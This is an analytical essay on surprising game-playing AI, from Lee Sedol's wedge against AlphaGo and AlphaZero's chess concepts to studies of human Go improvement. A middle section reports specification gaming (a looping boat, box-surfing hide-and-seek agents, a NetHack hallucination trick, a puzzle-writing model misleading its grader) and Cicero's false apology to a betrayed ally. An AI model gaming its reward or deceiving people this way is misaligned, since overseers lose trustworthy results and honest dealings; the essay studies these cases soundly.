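Lee had already lost the match by losing the first three games. In the fourth he played White and was behind again. At move 78 he wedged a stone between two black stones in the middle of the board, where AlphaGo stood to gain a large territory. Google put the chance of this move being played, too, at 1 in 10,000. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, an online discussion that began the same day, a strong British amateur who writes as Uberdude recalled an interview in which Hassabis had put the chance at less than 1 in 10,000. The two versions differ slightly, so the round number is best read as an order of magnitude.

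AlphaGo made a mistake on the next move. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes messages Hassabis posted during the game. The value network estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and the estimate collapsed only at move 87. For eight moves, the program's forecast of the outcome was badly wrong. AlphaGo never recovered, and it resigned.

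A low probability for Lee's move can explain only part of this. AlphaGo kept the relevant part of its search tree from one move to the next, so when an opponent played an expected move, much of the search for a reply was already done. Uberdude reasoned that AlphaGo had hardly searched the wedge beforehand and so had little to reuse. But the wedge was on the board before AlphaGo had to choose move 79, and it could then search the position for as long as its clock allowed. The wedge's low prior no longer mattered by then, so the search must also have evaluated the possible replies incorrectly.

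In his June talk, Huang offered two possible reasons. One was the horizon effect, in which a search stops just before the trouble becomes visible. The other was that the value network had been trained on too few similar positions. The two could easily have combined, because a program that cannot search to the end of a fight has to rely on its network's estimate of how the fight will turn out.

The search rule makes such an error worse. In the worked example, the natural moves had a value of 0, and the search tried the unlikely move after about 10,000 visits. If the value network had wrongly valued the natural moves at +0.4 (a 70% chance of winning), the search would not have tried the unlikely move until about 660,000 visits. The more a program overrates its usual replies, the longer it takes to try another. The example illustrates the mechanism and is not a reconstruction of move 79.

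The wedge did not work against correct play. According to Uberdude in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), two professionals commentating for the American Go Association could not find a way to make it succeed if Black answered properly. The Chinese champion Gu Li had called it a divine move, and someone else on Uberdude's forum asked whether it was godlike or a brilliant bluff. Uberdude later wrote that Black should have threatened to capture the wedging stone from below, and that a strong amateur could find this reply with some thought.

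Later programs support the sceptics, though one of them had some of the same difficulty with Lee's move as AlphaGo. In 2018 a Go player gave the position to Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on one of AlphaGo's successors. After about five million rounds of search, it had not tried Lee's wedge. When shown the move, it began with the same wrong reply as AlphaGo, but Black still won when it played out the rest of the game against itself. That makes the wedge look even less deadly, though the evidence is not ideal because Leela Zero missed the right reply. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) offers better evidence, reporting that KataGo still gives Black a comfortable lead after move 78.

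Move 37 was sound but changed little, while Move 78 should have failed but changed the result because AlphaGo answered it badly. Lee deserves credit for setting a problem that AlphaGo could not solve when ordinary moves would have lost slowly. Strong players often win from behind this way. Lee may have sensed how AlphaGo would react, or he may have had no better move.

Huang said that the latest version of AlphaGo found the correct reply, apparently because of further training. Someone in his audience then asked how many similar weaknesses remained in the network. Fixing one position could not show how many were left, because DeepMind had learned of this weakness only when Lee's play exposed it.

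### Yudkowsky's reading of the match

Yudkowsky wrote his essay on the match after AlphaGo's second win and posted it while the program was winning the third game. He added a cautionary note and a partial retreat after the fourth. The body of the essay is therefore close to a prediction, because he wrote it before the fourth game produced the evidence that fits it least.

Professionals who analysed the first two games thought that Lee was doing well and that the game turned in AlphaGo's favour only late on. Yudkowsky suspected instead that Lee's chances had shrunk steadily through small errors that people did not recognise as errors, on boards that still looked even. AlphaGo did not try to build the visible lead in territory that people had expected from a very strong player. Scientific American gives the example that it would choose a 90% chance of winning by two stones over an 85% chance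 of winning by fifty.

This was an avoidable failure to predict strategy. Silver and colleagues had stated in January that training rewarded AlphaGo with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. Observers could have foreseen from this that it would give up points to make a win more secure, even if they couldn't predict any of its moves. It is less certain that this tendency also explains why the professionals misread the first two games. After the fourth game, Yudkowsky himself acknowledged that nearly even games might be a quirk of AlphaGo's search method rather than a sign of superior play.

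Yudkowsky's boldest claim was about what he calls instrumental efficiency. A player is efficient relative to an observer if the observer can't identify any systematic flaw in its moves. He argued that if you think the best move is X and AlphaGo plays Y, you should conclude that you misjudged X or Y. He compared people who thought they had spotted AlphaGo's mistakes to people who think they can see a profitable pattern in share prices just by looking. To predict AlphaGo's next move, he argued, you might as well imagine a time machine that always returns a move leading to victory, and ask which move it would return.

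Move 37 seems to support Yudkowsky's view, since the professionals thought it was an error and were wrong. Move 79 counts against it, because an observer who preferred a different reply, and trusted their own reading over AlphaGo's reputation, would have been right. AlphaGo went on to play what Yudkowsky called strange, losing moves, which could be explained without assuming any hidden depth. The time machine comparison would have been a poor guide to that part of the game. Some knowledge of the program's training and search would have been a better one, though Yudkowsky had said people might as well give up on that kind of explanation.

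He backed away from his earlier claim only for AlphaGo. He wrote that chess programs had been free of such flaws for years and that everything he had said about efficiency still held for them. In 2016, that was a reasonable position if applied to people without a computer's help.

Writing about cognitive uncontainability, Yudkowsky said that people could not predict where AlphaGo would move because it searched more possibilities than they had time to consider, so its choice was often outside the set they were evaluating. The first reactions to move 37 support the claim that the choice was outside that set, although nobody had asked for a list of likely moves in advance. They give less support to his explanation. Professionals knew what a shoulder hit was and could have considered this one in seconds. They left it out because they had learned in childhood that such a move is not worth considering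 on the fifth line, so more time would have helped only if they had used some of it to question that rule.

Yudkowsky also saw the strong form in the match, but he was writing within days of the games, too soon to tell whether people were unable to understand a move or had not yet studied it. Move 37 certainly baffled people for an hour or two. The earlier match with Fan Hui provides a small piece of evidence against the strong form. In an informal game, Fan answered one of AlphaGo's moves differently from how the program had predicted, but in his commentary afterwards he preferred the predicted reply. This example concerns only one move, but it shows an expert coming to agree with the program's choice soon after the game.

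Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that AlphaGo had been concealing its strength, even though Lee had often seemed to be holding his own until he lost. The program had trained against itself and, he thought, probably had no model of human beings. However, the network that supplied its prior probabilities was, in a sense, such a model. The search used it to decide which of the opponent's replies to examine first, so AlphaGo looked first at what a strong amateur might do. It still had no representation of Lee in particular, or of what he believed about the game, and it would have needed something like that to deceive him.

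During the first game he had also written that a close match, won by three games to two, would surprise him most. He reasoned that human ability covers a narrow part of the range of possible ability, so a program that is improving fast is unlikely to be within it on a date chosen months ahead. The final score of 4–1 is consistent with this, and so is Huang's comparison of the two versions. AlphaGo had gained three to four stones in five months, much more than the difference between the best professionals. A single match is weak evidence for a general law, but he made a sensible forecast of the score even though he could not have predicted AlphaGo's moves.

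### "Superhuman with bugs"

Yudkowsky revised his view after Lee's win. He thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs" rather than only slightly better than Lee. In his view, most of its apparently stupid moves were too clever for people to understand, but a few really were stupid. He proposed the name "Kasparov Window" for the period in which a program is partly superhuman but still has flaws that a person can learn to exploit, and he admitted that this window might be wider than he had thought.

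The revised description fits the match better than the original, and it changes what an observer should do. If a program were efficient, people could safely defer to it whenever they disagreed with it. If it has bugs, a strange move may be the best on the board or a mistake caused by a bug, and an observer can't tell which from the program's record alone. Kasparov faced the same difficulty with Deep Blue, but at move 79 deferring to the program would have been the mistake.

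The fifth game, two days later, provided another case. Even after AlphaGo had won, Hassabis (2016), the head of the company that built it, could not say whether one of its early moves was a mistake. He wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that the move looked like one but could have been a creative and effective new move.

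## New strategies and exploited loopholes from self-taught agents, 2016 to 2022

AlphaGo started from human games, but many later programs learned mostly or entirely by trial and error. Some surprised people by finding a better plan within rules that everyone knew, as AlphaGo had with move 37. Others used something their designers did not know the environment allowed, such as a bug in a simulated world or a way to collect points without doing the task. Researchers call this second behavior specification gaming, which means scoring well by the stated measure in a way the designers did not intend.

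### Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned Go purely from self-play. The corners of the board are a good place to compare it with people. Territory takes the fewest stones to enclose there, because two edges of the board already form part of the boundary, and players have spent centuries refining standard corner sequences, called joseki.

In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver says the program found all the human joseki for itself over 40 days of training, then dropped some of them for sequences people had not known. "All" is probably an exaggeration, since joseki dictionaries list thousands of variations. Top players now study the new sequences and use them in competition.

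An observer who expected AlphaGo Zero to play the corners like a person would have been right for part of the training but wrong later. Silver attributes both the resemblance and the later departure to self-play, which tries small variations, keeps whatever works against the current version of the program, and builds on it millions of times. Human players improved in a similar way over far fewer games, so it makes sense that the program found some of the same sequences and then went further.

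### AlphaZero's chess

AlphaZero applied the same method to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In a 1,000-game match against the chess program Stockfish, which DeepMind reported in *Science* in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, taking about 57% of the available points. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero therefore depended much more on its network's evaluation of each position.

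Players who studied AlphaZero's games noticed in particular that it often advanced the pawn at the edge of the board towards the enemy king and gave up pawns for advantages that mattered only many moves later. It did both as White in one game from the 2017 paper.

On move 7 AlphaZero offered a pawn in the centre, and by move 15 it was two pawns down, with five against seven. In return, its pieces came into play faster. One of Stockfish's knights stayed on its starting square until move 21, and one of its rooks until move 28. On move 17 AlphaZero pushed its h-pawn, at the kingside edge of the board, two squares forward. Stockfish answered by moving its own h-pawn one square, and six moves later it moved its f-pawn one square. After that, none of Stockfish's pawns could guard g6, a square close to its king. AlphaZero put a bishop there on move 27 and kept it there for nine moves. AlphaZero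 won back one pawn on move 36 and the other on move 38, the programs exchanged queens, and AlphaZero won the endgame on move 70.

In 1996 Deep Blue gave up a pawn against Kasparov because it had calculated how to win it back. AlphaZero's search probably did not reach from move 15 to move 38, so its decision to play on two pawns down must have depended largely on the value network. But chess players have given up pawns for quick development for centuries, and a club player can follow the game with a few notes. Players would have been surprised mainly by how much material AlphaZero gave up and how long it waited to benefit.

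### Did AlphaZero find a shortcut?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) conclude in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that AlphaZero found no secret shortcuts in chess. The best evidence for this comes from *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), which tested whether the network contained ideas that human players would recognise.

The researchers used probes, which are simple formulas for detecting a chess idea in a network's internal numbers. AlphaZero's network has 20 layers, and each produces 16,384 numbers for a given position. A probe uses a weighted sum of a few of a layer's numbers to predict, for example, whether a player can capture the enemy queen. If the prediction works on new positions, the layer contains that information in an easily readable form. The researchers took ideas from Stockfish's scoring formula, wrote another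 116 themselves, and used positions from 100,000 recorded human games. For comparison, they also ran probes on the board position alone and with random targets in place of the chess ideas.

The network had learned many human chess ideas. After it had trained enough, a probe on its tenth layer could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. In all 12 of the cases where the probe most overestimated White's position, Black's queen was open to capture, usually halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish calculates such exchanges to the end before it scores a position, so a chess player could understand even this disagreement.

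The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation using only the difference between the two sides' counts of each kind of piece. As training went on, the weights in their formula approached the values that beginners learn, in which a knight is worth about three pawns and a queen about nine. This is strong support for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, because a program that won by ignoring material would not have valued the pieces as textbooks do. But the weights are averages, so they do not show how AlphaZero treats an exceptional position, such as the one in which it played for twenty moves with two fewer pawns than its opponent.

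Probes can also find only the ideas that someone thought to look for. They show correlation, so the network may contain the information without using it as a person would. Some ideas, especially about pawns, hardly showed up, though that may be a limitation of the method. McGrath and colleagues studied the network alone, but AlphaZero is superhuman when the network is combined with search.

The comparison with human history gives weaker support. McGrath and colleagues measured the spread of first moves in bits. An untrained network gives the 20 legal first moves equal probability, a spread of 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, three separate runs had narrowed this to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, about the same as choosing evenly among seven or eight moves, though some of that spread comes from randomness deliberately added in training. Human play instead became more varied, from 0.33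 bits before 1800, when people nearly always moved the king's pawn, to 1.87 bits among top players by the end of the twentieth century.

These opposite directions provide little evidence about shortcuts, since they follow from the starting points. The more important result is that AlphaZero ended up with openings that people already played. It adopted the two most popular first moves soon after 25,000 training steps. By about 60,000, it assigned 80% of its probability to four standard replies to the king's pawn opening.

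In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies, and McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between them. Two of four AlphaZero training runs gave the older reply a probability above 85%, and the other two gave about 90% to the Berlin defence, which players long thought slightly worse. Someone who knew chess theory could have named both replies in advance, but even AlphaZero's builders could not have said which one the next run would choose.

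Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion who had made the Berlin Defence popular and who co-wrote the paper, also compared early versions of AlphaZero by reading their games. Before he saw any measurements, he concluded that the program had learned the value of pieces first and king safety later, which matched the measurements.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games contain features missing from human games, and describes using some of them to teach grandmasters. AlphaZero therefore learned something new about chess, but it found no shortcut in the sense of a quick way to win that makes human chess knowledge irrelevant. With such a shortcut, it would hardly have drawn 839 of 1,000 games. Chess may have no shortcut to find, so AlphaZero's failure to find one is poor evidence about subjects that people have studied less.

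### Bets and fleets that experts avoided

In poker, players cannot see each other's cards, and they may bet on a weak hand to scare opponents into giving up. Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat leading professionals at two-player, no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. The result shocked the poker world, partly because professionals had beaten a program in 2015. Brown recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that the professionals lost even though they received a log each evening of every hand Libratus had held that day. Players normally see perhaps a third of the hands that go to a showdown.

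People usually bet between a quarter of the pot (the money already at stake) and all of it. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. Suppose the pot is $100, no cards are left to come, and the bettor has either an unbeatable hand or nothing. If the bet is $100, the opponent must risk $100 to win $200, so calling pays only if more than a third of such bets are bluffs. If the bet is $10,000, the opponent must risk $10,000 to win $10,100, so calling pays only if at least 49.75% are bluffs. The bettor can therefore bluff almost as often as it bets an unbeatable hand, and an opponent with the second-best hand has no good response.

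Huge bets lose money when the wrong proportion of them are bluffs. Brown says that good players had ignored huge bets as a tactic because they associated them with bad players, who bet everything for no reason. After the match, the professionals said they would make such bets more often.

Diplodocus, a program Meta introduced in 2022, found an unexpected way to play Germany in the board game Diplomacy. Each player controls a European power before the First World War, and all players reveal their orders at the same time. Diplodocus played a version in which players may not talk. Markus Zijlstra, an expert who worked on another of Meta's Diplomacy programs, told Dharna and colleagues that Diplodocus relied mainly on fleets, although Germany is traditionally an army power. It attacked Scandinavia and left its border with France weak. Most French players didn't attack, because they did not see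 a naval Germany as a threat. In another game, as England, Diplodocus gave up its entire homeland, retook it later and finished in a very strong position.

Zijlstra easily explained all of this afterwards, so it supports only the weaker form of cognitive uncontainability. It is still useful evidence because it concerns a strategy rather than a single move, but nobody has independently shown that the naval plan is sound. It worked against opponents who misjudged it, and it might stop working once French players learn to attack. Zijlstra thinks experienced players could improve their average results with the opening, but he will not play all of it himself because he hates the thought of throwing away a good game.

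He adds that people get "trained out of" such all-or-nothing play as they gain experience. Experts had likewise learned to dismiss the huge poker bets and the shoulder hit on the fifth line in Go, usually for good reasons that did not apply in every situation. A list of likely strategies based on expert practice may therefore leave out some that a beginner would have tried.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among walls, boxes and ramps. The agents could move the boxes and ramps or lock them in place. The hiders scored +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. The scoring did not reward using objects. At the start of each game, the seekers had to stand still while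 the hiders prepared.

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to make a shelter by blocking doorways with boxes and locking the boxes in place. The seekers needed another 75 million games to learn to push a ramp against a wall and climb over. About 10 million games later, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before the seekers could move.

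The researchers expected this to be the last stage, since the seekers seemed to have no other way over a wall. But after 380 million games, the seekers were pushing a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp onto the box, and riding it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building anything.

The agents could ride boxes because the simulator let them move by applying a force to their own bodies, whether or not they were touching the ground. An agent on top of a box could therefore hold on to it and push itself along, and the box moved with it. A person could not move a real crate this way because they would have nothing to push against.

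The shelters and the locked ramps were new plans that used objects in ways the researchers could have hoped for. Riding a box was a loophole, and OpenAI described some of the strategies as ones "we did not know our environment supported." The hiders found another loophole by pushing a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the outer wall and out of the game. In an early version with no outer limits, they picked up a wall or a box and ran away with it forever. Dharna and colleagues write that this made the hiders win every time, while Packt Hub, a technology news site, says it happened only in rare cases. OpenAI stopped it by adding walls and a penalty for leaving the play area.

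Testing could easily have missed the riding. It appeared some 270 million games after the previous stage, and anyone who stopped watching in between would have had a list of strategies that looked complete. The scale of training mattered too. OpenAI found that runs which learned from smaller batches of experience at a time never even reached the ramp-locking stage within the games allotted to them, so a small trial run would have falsely reassured the designers.

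### A boat race and an arcade bug

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course and earn points by hitting targets. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximise those points. Its designers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

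DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, which makes learning easier by rewarding steps towards a goal. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". In a potential-based version, each place on the course would have a fixed progress value, and the boat would score only the change in that value as it moved. Moving from 30 to 40 would earn 10 points and drifting back to 30 would lose them, so a lap of the lagoon would earn nothing. If the boat instead gets 10 points for each target and the targets keep reappearing, a lap that hits three of them earns 30 points every time until the game ends.

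An ordinary person who knew that the targets reappeared and that the agent would pursue only points could have predicted this by finding the lagoon on a map. The designers would have been right to predict a high score, just as Yudkowsky's weak chess player is right to predict that Kasparov will win. But they were wrong about what the agent's training rewarded, much like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory.

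The bug in the arcade game Q*bert was much harder to foresee. In this game, a character hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks to play it using a simple form of artificial evolution. In each round, they made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, had them all play, and moved the network towards a weighted average of the best 50. One network finished the first level and then hopped about in a seemingly random pattern. The game did not go on to the next level, but the cubes began to flash and the score shot up, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

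That network averaged about 263,000 points over 30 test games, while the next best run averaged under 17,000. It scored low in 22 of the 30 games, so the other eight must have averaged close to a million points. The only difference between the games was a short random delay at the start. Testing would have revealed the bug, but a quick check could have missed it. If every game has the same 22-in-30 chance of not showing the bug, a tester who ran three games would miss it about 39% of the time, and would need to run ten to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once.

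### How common loopholes are

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new and come directly from the people involved. They separate flaws in the score, as in the boat race, from flaws in the environment, as in hide-and-seek, though they acknowledge that the border is fuzzy. The accounts involve several training methods, so loopholes are unlikely to be a quirk of just one.

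The paper calls such behaviour commonplace, but its evidence cannot show how common it is. Its stories were chosen because they were surprising, and few researchers would write in about an agent that learned exactly what they intended. Nobody can work out a rate without knowing how many projects went as planned. Chrabaszcz and colleagues come a little closer, since they trained on eight games and reported bugs in one, but that is a tiny sample and includes only the bugs they noticed.

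The collection does show that the problem persists in agents newer than the early game-playing ones. In a 2024 case, an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The researchers guided its exploration with a language model's estimates of what looked like progress, and the software recorded success in 40% of games, far more than with earlier methods. But the agent was exploiting a loophole. It stayed on the first level, killed a yellow mold and ate it, which made its character hallucinate. Monsters then changed their appearance at random until one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the software counted this as reaching the Oracle. Earlier agents had not found the trick, possibly because they explored less well.

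In another case from the same year, one language model wrote programming puzzles and a second sorted them by the skills they required. The first began adding comments listing skills the puzzles did not need, which misled the second. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code.

Dharna and colleagues argue that broadly trained models of this kind can "supercharge" the old failures. The NetHack case fits that view, but one of their own examples is evidence against it. An agent that had learned Minecraft from videos of people playing earned its reward by using a glitch that made an item appear in its inventory without being crafted. A version trained only on the opening minutes of human games did not exploit the glitch, probably because it already knew how to craft the item. Greater ability can help an agent find a loophole, but it can also make the intended route more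 rewarding. The cases do not show which effect is stronger overall.

### The limits in force

Diplodocus surprised its opponents when it abandoned England, but they still knew every order it could legally give. A new strategy within fixed rules does not change which actions are possible, so people can still rely on the rules to contain the program. A loophole shows that people were wrong about which actions were possible. The hide-and-seek designers thought that a seeker needed a movable ramp to get over a wall, and the hiders' defence of locking the ramps worked only as long as that was true. A safety policy that lists the abilities a model would need to cause harm depends on the same kind of belief about what is necessary.

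Researchers can miss a false belief of this sort even while they are measuring results. In experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II, Jakob Foerster and his colleagues saw their agents' rewards rising and thought the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the games, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area where they had control, and the game's built-in program then took over and won the battles for them.

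As Yudkowsky pointed out, an agent can surprise people without being cleverer than they are. These agents tried so many things that they came across loopholes in environments their designers did not fully understand. A system that gets only a few attempts may never find such loopholes unless it understands its environment well enough to work them out.

Cicero, the Meta program that Zijlstra worked on, negotiated with other players in Diplomacy. Its designers made its messages match its plans so that it would generally not lie about them, and added a filter to remove messages that would harm its position. When Cicero planned to betray an ally, any honest message would have revealed the plan, so the filter removed every message and Cicero sent nothing. On the next turn it often apologised for not having seen the ally's message in time, presumably because people say this in the games it had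 learned from. The rule about honest plans did not prevent the false apology, which concerned the past. According to Zijlstra, the ally often accepted the excuse and kept working with Cicero.

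## How far people came to understand the moves, 2016 to 2026

By 2020, move 37 no longer looked strange to professional Go players. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver said that people had come to see such a move as reasonable and that it was now part of Go knowledge, like AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences.

This suggests that the moves were always within human understanding and may only have been unfamiliar, so people needed a few years to get used to them. The objection is strong if players learned why the moves work, but much weaker if they only learned which ones to copy, since anyone can copy a move without knowing its purpose.

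### Professional play before and after AlphaGo

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues looked for the programs' influence in more than 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game because their earlier work suggested that people learned from AI mainly in that part.

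KataGo was the judge. In each position it chose a move of its own, and the researchers compared the player's chances of winning after the two moves:

decision quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the human's move)

If KataGo's move gave a 52% chance and the professional's gave 49%, the professional scored 97.

The researchers measured each game's novelty by finding the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in their collection. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a new sequence at move 10 scored 50 and one at move 25 scored 35.

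The quality of Go players' decisions hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and strong programs became available to everyone. Novelty also rose sharply. Before the programs arrived, the first novel move in a game was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points, as novel moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

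The study has no comparison group of professionals who never saw the programs, so it cannot prove that the programs caused the change. But it would be a strange coincidence if players had gone two generations without improving and then improved for some other reason in exactly those years. A bigger problem is that the study uses KataGo to rate play, and many professionals study with KataGo or similar programs. A player who has learned to choose the moves KataGo rates highly will therefore score well. Still, KataGo is far stronger than any person, so agreeing with it usually does mean playing better.

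### Did players just memorise the openings?

Shin and colleagues tested whether professionals had simply memorised the programs' moves. They removed the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices also improved, as did moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games had reached a new sequence by move 21. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, dated just before the change, so that anything players had copied from those games would no longer count as new, and they still found a rise in novelty.

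A competitive Go player who writes as tuesdaybornwhale argued in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (September 2025) that these tests rest on a mistaken view of how people memorise Go. Chess players can memorise whole positions, but Go players learn local sequences, mostly in the corners, which hardly affect each other early in the game. In one of the writer's practice games, the full sequence was new from move 7, yet at move 36 both players were still following patterns they knew.

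If a player has memorised 20 sequences for each of the four corners, those sequences can combine in 160,000 ways, even before counting different move orders. Almost any game will therefore look new as a whole, even though every part of it is familiar. Adding 600,000 program moves to the record does not remove this problem, because players can still combine the same local sequences differently.

The test that removes KataGo's first choices has a similar weakness. According to tuesdaybornwhale, the opening often has more than ten moves of nearly equal value, and strong players know KataGo's evaluations of many of them. A professional's move can therefore be memorised even when it isn't KataGo's first choice.

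The rest of the game might settle the matter, since nobody can memorise moves for the complicated fights that follow. A 2021 study by some of the same researchers found that the improvement stopped at about move 60 of a game that lasts around 240. tuesdaybornwhale concludes that the programs have had minimal effect on human performance, because most of the important decisions come later. *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* (2026) makes the same argument, but it refers to its writer's own earlier analysis of the data and appears to be by the same player, so it is not independent support.

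*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) also found that players improved most early in the game. It compared 749,190 professional moves with a program's choices and found that players agreed with the program more often. An earlier draft, *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), reports that players made fewer errors and that their worst mistakes became smaller. The draft covered about 30 moves a game across 25,033 games, so it shows little about play after the opening.

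The gain in the opening was also small. A player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves, and 30 improvements of 0.60 percentage points add up to 18 percentage points. On tuesdaybornwhale's computer, giving White one extra point of territory on an empty board raises White's chance of winning from 44% to 60%. By this rough conversion, professionals' whole gain in the opening is worth a little more than one point of territory. One point can decide a game between professionals, but they remain much weaker than the programs. Lantz reports in *Go Lives* that professionals still lose about 90% of their casual games against the program FineArt when they start with two extra stones.

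The critic is convincing about memorisation but less so about the later game, partly because of a flaw in the measure that tuesdaybornwhale describes. When one side has only a 10% chance of winning, even a terrible move cannot lower that chance by 15 percentage points. Many games are lopsided by the middle, so players could improve there without changing the measure much. Better openings may also leave games closer at move 60, so each later mistake would lower the chance of winning more than it used to, which could hide an improvement. Counting lost points of territory would be a fairer test.

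Lee Sedol thinks the players' understanding is real. 장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, a Korean newspaper report, quotes him as saying that a player who understands about three in ten of the moves a program suggests can reach the top ranks. He said that after years of study, players understood the programs much better and began to play a human style of Go again. He now believes he would need extra stones against Shin Jin-seo, the best current player, and credits the programs for the gap. Lee retired in 2019, so lack of practice may explain some of the gap.

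His estimate of three in ten was probably a figure of speech, but it suggests that the best players understand some of the programs' moves and copy others without understanding them. Understanding and copying look the same in the opening data. To tell them apart, someone would have to teach players an unfamiliar idea and see whether they could use it in a position they had never studied.

### Extracting ideas from AlphaZero

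Schut, Tomašev and colleagues ran such a test with four of the world's best chess players. They first described it in 2023, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, and again in 2025, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. McGrath and colleagues had shown that AlphaZero shares many concepts with human players, so the researchers first had to find ideas that people did not already have.

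The researchers began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. One version was slightly stronger, so its choice was likely to depend on something the program had learned near the end of its training. In each position, AlphaZero's search produced a top-ranked line of play and several weaker ones. The researchers then looked for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that distinguished the top-ranked line from the rest.

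Suppose a layer of the network had only three numbers. At the first step, the preferred line gives 2, 5 and 1, while a weaker line gives 2, 3 and 4. At the next step, the preferred line gives 3, 6 and 1, and the weaker one gives 3, 4 and 0. Only the second number is higher in the preferred line both times, so the pattern is "a high second number". Real layers have thousands of numbers, and a pattern is a weighted sum that uses as few of them as possible. For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers looked for a sum that stays lower in the preferred line.

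Schut and colleagues call each pattern a concept. Many concepts were useless or applied to only one position, so the researchers next checked whether another program could learn them. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a given concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They kept the concept if this training helped the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

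The last filter tested for novelty. The researchers collected the patterns that the network produces on positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if they could always rebuild it more accurately from the patterns for AlphaZero's games than from the same number of patterns for grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

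A concept that passes the novelty filter fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but someone may still have thought of it before. Separate evidence suggests that strong chess networks move away from human ideas as they process a position. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, could detect human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of a network that plays at grandmaster level, but with only 50 to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers.

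Even Schut and colleagues struggle to put the surviving concepts into words. In one example, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack with a rook capture. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the back row to regroup on the other side of the board. The researchers describe this concept only roughly, as piece manoeuvres that span the board. They therefore taught the grandmasters with examples alone.

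### What the grandmasters learned

All four grandmasters held or had held world championship titles. Each was given puzzles on three or four concepts, four per concept, and had to find the best continuation. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

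| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before study | Puzzles solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (0%) | 5 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 (33%) | 7 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 (25%) | 5 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 (38%) | 7 (44%) |

The first three players had 12 puzzles in each test. The 2025 version lists 16 puzzles in the fourth player's first test and 15 in the last, which would make that player's final score 47%. But it still reports a gain of 6 percentage points, which matches the 44% in the 2023 version, so one of the printed figures is probably a mistake. Either way, the group went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to a little under half.

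One grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four on a concept that involves creating a small weakness in the opponent's position and exploiting it much later. In one of these puzzles, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first put it on g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. The detour seems to waste a move, but the advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, so a few moves later AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop. White stands better with the pawn on h6 but would be losing if it had not advanced.

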